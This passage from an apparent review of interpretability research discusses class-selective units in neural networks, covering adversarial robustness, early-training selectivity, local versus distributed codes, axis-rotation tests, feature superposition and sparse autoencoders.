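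Less selective networks lost accuracy faster as adversarial changes to the image grew. The attacks used the network's own gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error, and changed each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Training on attacked images raised mean CCMAS, and stronger attacks during training raised it more. Selectivity made no difference to accuracy on unaltered photographs collected because classifiers tend to misclassify them.

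Leavitt and Morcos attribute the difference to how consistently units respond to changes in the input. In less selective networks, small pixel changes affected the output more, and a unit's sensitivity to them varied less from image to image. An attacker can therefore rely on more units to respond. Attacks also changed early-layer activations along many more independent directions than ordinary distortions did, especially in less selective networks.

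Raised activations might produce the same weakness. A small pixel change has no effect on a ReLU unit's output while the unit's input is well below zero. If a network has a lower CCMAS because its units are active for more images, more of those units will respond to an attack, regardless of how much class information they carry. This is a conjecture, but until it is ruled out, the robustness results don't show that class information itself protects a network.

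### Selective units early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn selectivity if they can be accurate without much of it. Omkar Ranadive and colleagues suggest in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* that early and intermediate layers need selective units only at the beginning of training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured CCMAS after each one. CCMAS rose sharply in all layers during the first epoch. It then fell for several epochs in the early and intermediate layers before levelling off, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

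The researchers also removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In two of the three earlier groups of layers, this did more damage in the first epochs than later. Even in those epochs, removing units at random did more damage than removing the most selective ones. The most selective units were more important than random ones only in the last group, and this held throughout training. This supports the view that late layers use selective units.

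The main experiment applied a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) to the early and intermediate layers. Networks penalized from the start became much less accurate than ordinary ones, but those penalized only after the first pass through the training data, or from the fifth epoch, did almost as well as ordinary networks. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is essential during a critical period at the start of training. They propose that the network is almost linear during this period, so later layers can reuse crude class signals from earlier ones.

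A further test weakens this conclusion. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network recovered its lost accuracy by about the twentieth, so missing the early rise in selectivity did no lasting harm. Accuracy stayed low only if the penalty started while the weights were still random and then continued.

The size of the penalty may explain this. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes starts with a classification error of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. With α at −20, a mean CCMAS of .3 adds 6 to the objective, so at the start of training, lowering CCMAS can reduce the objective almost as much as learning to classify can. Later, the network has already learned useful features, so the same penalty does less harm. A mild penalty, with α at −1, made little difference even when applied from the start.

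In the smaller networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity had no early peak in the first two of the three penalized groups of layers, yet a strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training still reduced accuracy. The harm may therefore come from the penalty's general effect on early learning, and not only from the loss of selective units.

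## Are selective units compatible with distributed representation?

Researchers who agree on what a unit responds to can still disagree about what kind of code it belongs to. Unit 155, the highly selective "i" unit that Bowers's group removed without harming the network, may have been a spare local code or one part of a distributed pattern. The network's direction for "i" in activation space may also have run close to the unit's axis.

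### Three readings of a selective unit

Bowers and colleagues argue that networks sometimes learn local codes, especially when a task requires them to hold several items at once. Gale and colleagues, including Bowers, call the most selective units in recurrent networks "grandmother cell" units, but they don't claim that all networks learn them.

Martin treats selective units as the narrow end of a range that distributed codes allow, as Földiák's table illustrates. In his view, anyone who calls a unit localist has to show that other units do not represent the same thing, either by removing the unit or by analysing the weights or the sparsity of the code. Plaut and McClelland's position is similar, since they let the task and the training determine how many units are active.

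Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe features as directions. The activations of a layer with m units define a point in a space with m axes, one per unit. If feature i is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, the activations are:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + ...

A feature whose direction runs along one unit's axis affects only that unit. The unit is selective for the feature if no other feature's direction has a component along the same axis. A feature whose direction runs between axes affects several units.

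The three readings make different predictions, though they overlap.

| Reading | Removing a selective unit | Other informative units | Rotating the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local code | The network fails on that item and little else, unless it has a duplicate unit | Duplicates at most | Selectivity falls, because each new axis mixes several dedicated units |
| Narrow end of a distributed code | Anything from no effect to complete failure | Usually many | No firm prediction |
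| Direction in activation space | Damage depends on how much of the direction lies on that unit, and extends to other features that use the unit | As many as the direction spans | Selectivity falls if features line up with units, and otherwise stays about the same |

The ablation results do not consistently favour one reading. The grammatical number units behaved much like local codes when researchers removed them, but the most selective letter units did not, and other units carried much the same information as the sentiment unit. Martin's reading fits all these results, but mainly because it rules out so little. Bowers's reading becomes almost as flexible once it allows duplicate units. Rotation tests the more specific claim that the unit axes differ from other directions in the space.

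### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, inferred that a layer's activation space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. They took a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and found the test images that most activated single units. They then did the same for random directions, each a weighted sum of all the units in the layer. In both cases, the digits they found had something in common, such as a rounded lower stroke for one unit and a loop at the lower left for one random direction. They got the same result with AlexNet on photographs.

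They judged the rows by eye and gave no score or count. A row of ten 2s is easy to describe, whatever produced it. They also acknowledged that the images that most strongly activate a unit or direction do not show how it behaves on the rest of the data.

Bau and colleagues tested the same claim with Network Dissection. Rotating the axes should reduce the number of interpretable concepts if training aligns concepts with units, but only change which concepts appear if they lie in most directions. The researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. This replaces the 256 activations at each position with 256 new combinations of them, in which a typical unit has a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative.

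The rotated directions matched 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the units did, and partial rotations reduced the number by less. Rotation doesn't destroy information, because reversing it before the next layer restores every classification exactly. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a newer collection of scenes. The number of concepts fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more.

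The two studies disagree mainly because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the strongest activations, whereas Network Dissection measures overlap across the whole dataset. For example, the strongest images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but over the full dataset that direction overlapped with heads less than the best single unit did. A likely reason is that a few units have unusually large weights in any random combination. Images that strongly activate one of those units reach the top of the list and look alike, while further down the list the small contributions of the other units make the pattern less clear.

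The 2013 result is therefore stronger evidence against judging units by the images that activate them most than against the units being selective. It also weakens early reports of object detectors that relied on such images, since random directions might have looked nearly as convincing.

The 80 per cent figure counts distinct concepts, so it would exaggerate the loss if many rotated directions matched the same few concepts. It also compares units only with random directions, and carefully chosen directions might match more concepts than either.

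### Why the unit axes can be special

ReLU acts on each unit separately, which favors giving each feature its own unit. Suppose L is the strength of evidence for a lamp and B is the strength of evidence for a bed. If each has its own unit, ReLU leaves both unchanged. If the two units instead receive L + B and L − B, ReLU can erase information. Strong evidence for a bed and none for a lamp (B = 2, L = 0) gives 2 and −2, which ReLU turns into 2 and 0. Moderate evidence for both (B = 1, L = 1) also gives 2 and 0, so the next layer receives the same values from these units in both cases.

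Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged if something in the network's design encourages features to line up with them. They demonstrated the effect by training small networks to reproduce a list of invented features from a smaller hidden layer. When the hidden units had no activation function, any rotation of the hidden layer gave an equivalent network, and single units had no clear meaning. When they added ReLU to the hidden layer and trained on the same data, many units came to represent just one feature.

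This is direct evidence that the activation function can produce selective units, but the task was artificial. The hidden ReLU did not help with the task, and training removed its effect where possible, for example through positive biases that kept every unit active. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks to calculate absolute values, which requires ReLU, and again found units dedicated to single features.

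### High scores by chance

A search over many units and classes can find a high score even if the units carry no information about the classes. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, a dataset has 100 classes of ten images each, and all the activations are random. For any one unit and class, the chance that all ten images are among the third that activate the unit most is about (1/3)¹⁰, or one in 59,000. There are 100,000 pairs of units and classes, so the search should find one or two for which this happens. Each has a hit rate of 1 and a correct-rejection rate of about .67, so its maximum informedness is at least .67. The average for Martin's trained digit networks is about the same, although he had far more images per class.

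How high a score can get by chance depends more on the number of images than on the number of units. With 1,000 images per class instead of ten, the best of the 100,000 scores would almost certainly be below .1. Chance is therefore a minor concern for AlexNet's monarch units but a serious one for a search based on 60 questionnaire statements.

The most direct check is to shuffle the class labels, score the trained units again and see how high the best score is. Researchers seem to have used this check less than the alternatives. Morcos et al. and Martin shuffled labels before training, which changes what the network learns and so does not measure the effect of the search. Dravid et al. ran a similar check on neurons shared between models. When they broke the correspondence between the inputs to two trained models, the number of shared neurons no longer grew regularly with model size.

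To tell whether training produced a unit's selectivity, researchers must compare the trained network with an untrained one; shuffling the labels is not enough. Le and colleagues, Vankov and Bowers, Martin (in his recurrent networks), and Dravid and colleagues all made this comparison. Bau and colleagues also included an untrained AlexNet.

A third comparison is between units and other directions in the same trained layer, obtained by rotating the axes. Network Dissection tests 256 units against 1,197 concepts, or about 306,000 pairs, and keeps the best concept for each unit. The rotated directions went through the same search, so the number of comparisons cannot explain why they matched fewer concepts than the units did. Gurnee and colleagues used the same idea in 2024 when they compared neurons across GPT-2 models with random mixtures of neurons.

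### More features than units

Feature superposition lets a layer store more features than it has units, provided that the features are rarely active together. In the simplest case, a single hidden unit without an activation function stores two features as the difference between them:

h = x₁ − x₂

The output layer recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is active, at strength .8, then h is .8 and the outputs are .8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, at strength .5, then h is .3 and the outputs are .3 and 0, which are both wrong. Errors occur only when both features are active, which is also when the superposition catastrophe occurs in memory tasks.

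Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other. Suppose active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each feature is active for a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, storing both gives a total squared error of about .003 per input, compared with .031 for storing one. If both are always active, the errors are .33 and .08, so storing only one is better. Elhage and colleagues found that the solution switched abruptly between such options as they varied how often features were active and how much each one mattered.

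Their network had five features and two hidden dimensions. When all five features were always active, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was active for 20 per cent of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 10 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Those hidden layers had no activation function, so their axes had no special role. To study single units, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with ten features and five ReLU hidden units. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest error.

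| Share of inputs for which each feature is active | Units with one feature | Polysemantic units | Features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| About 20–50% | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5–8% | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 5 | 10 |

In the second row, the three most important features each have their own unit, and two polysemantic units together represent the next three. One of those three features activates the first polysemantic unit, another activates the second, and the last activates both. In the bottom row, each feature corresponds to a pair of units, and five units form ten pairs.

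Selective and polysemantic units can therefore develop in the same layer during the same training. The activation function favours one feature per unit, but sharing becomes more likely as the number of features grows. The most important features tend to keep their own units longest. A similar trade-off seems to occur in larger networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that replacing the usual activation function with the softmax linear unit gave more neurons a single meaning but made others harder to interpret.

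However, a polysemantic unit does not prove feature superposition. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a layer with enough room for every feature can still have polysemantic units if its features lie along rotated axes. They also describe a hypothetical case that fits neither side of the older debate, in which each of 100 units represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Each feature uses only one unit, as in a local code, but every unit represents two features.

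Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. They chose the features in their simulations, but nobody has a list of the features in a real network. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. This definition also treats a local code, with one neuron per feature, as the ideal case, although their theory is about distributed codes.

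*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions whether directions are the right units of analysis. Doubling all of a layer's activations leaves their direction unchanged but can switch units in later layers on or off. The same direction can therefore have different effects at different strengths.

### Directions learned by sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a researcher can look for better directions than the unit axes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to find such directions from the activations of one layer. Its encoder converts the activations into a list that is usually several times longer, and its decoder reconstructs them from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Each entry, or latent unit, has its own direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers must then work out what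 each entry represents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder units with the original units of CLIP, scoring each unit on how far it responds to a single concept. When the autoencoder had the same number of units as the layer, about 90 per cent of its units scored higher than the original units of the same rank. In very wide autoencoders, the share of high-scoring units fell, but their number still rose.

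*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measures how often concepts share units in language models. For each concept, it lists the 80 units with the highest mean activation. On a dataset of parts of speech, about 38 per cent of the listed units in the original model were listed for more than one concept, compared with about 18 per cent in an autoencoder with 16,000 units.

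Width alone could explain part of that fall. With ten concepts and random lists, about 31 per cent of the listed units would be shared in a layer of 2,000 units, but only 4 per cent in a layer of 16,000. The CLIP comparison avoids this because the widths were equal. In both studies, though, the training objective rewards few active units, which tends to make units selective whatever they represent. An autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained network would show how much selectivity the objective produces by itself.

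Some evidence suggests that the learned directions reflect real structure in the activations. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reports that these directions compress activations more efficiently than random control directions or the directions of greatest variation found by principal component analysis. It also says that efficient compression does not guarantee that each direction has one meaning a person can understand.

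The directions also depend on training choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the starting weights, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the scaling of the decoder. Scaling matters because one common penalty adds up the sizes of the latent activations. Halving every activation and doubling the decoder's weights halves this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active units.

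Scores for whether a unit has a single meaning also have problems, because some need a list of labelled concepts and others need a separate network to measure how similar two inputs are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither, so researchers now have several competing measures, as they do for class selectivity.

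*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) raises a more basic objection by finding that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons are sparse, as are those made of learned directions. A circuit is a set of connected units that together produce a particular behaviour, and many researchers have traced circuits through learned directions because they assumed that neurons would give large, tangled ones. The paper suggests that changes in transformer design may be making neuron activations sparser. Recent circuit studies have not used neurons as a baseline, so nobody knows how much sparse autoencoders improve on them. The paper recommends including this baseline in tests of any new method.
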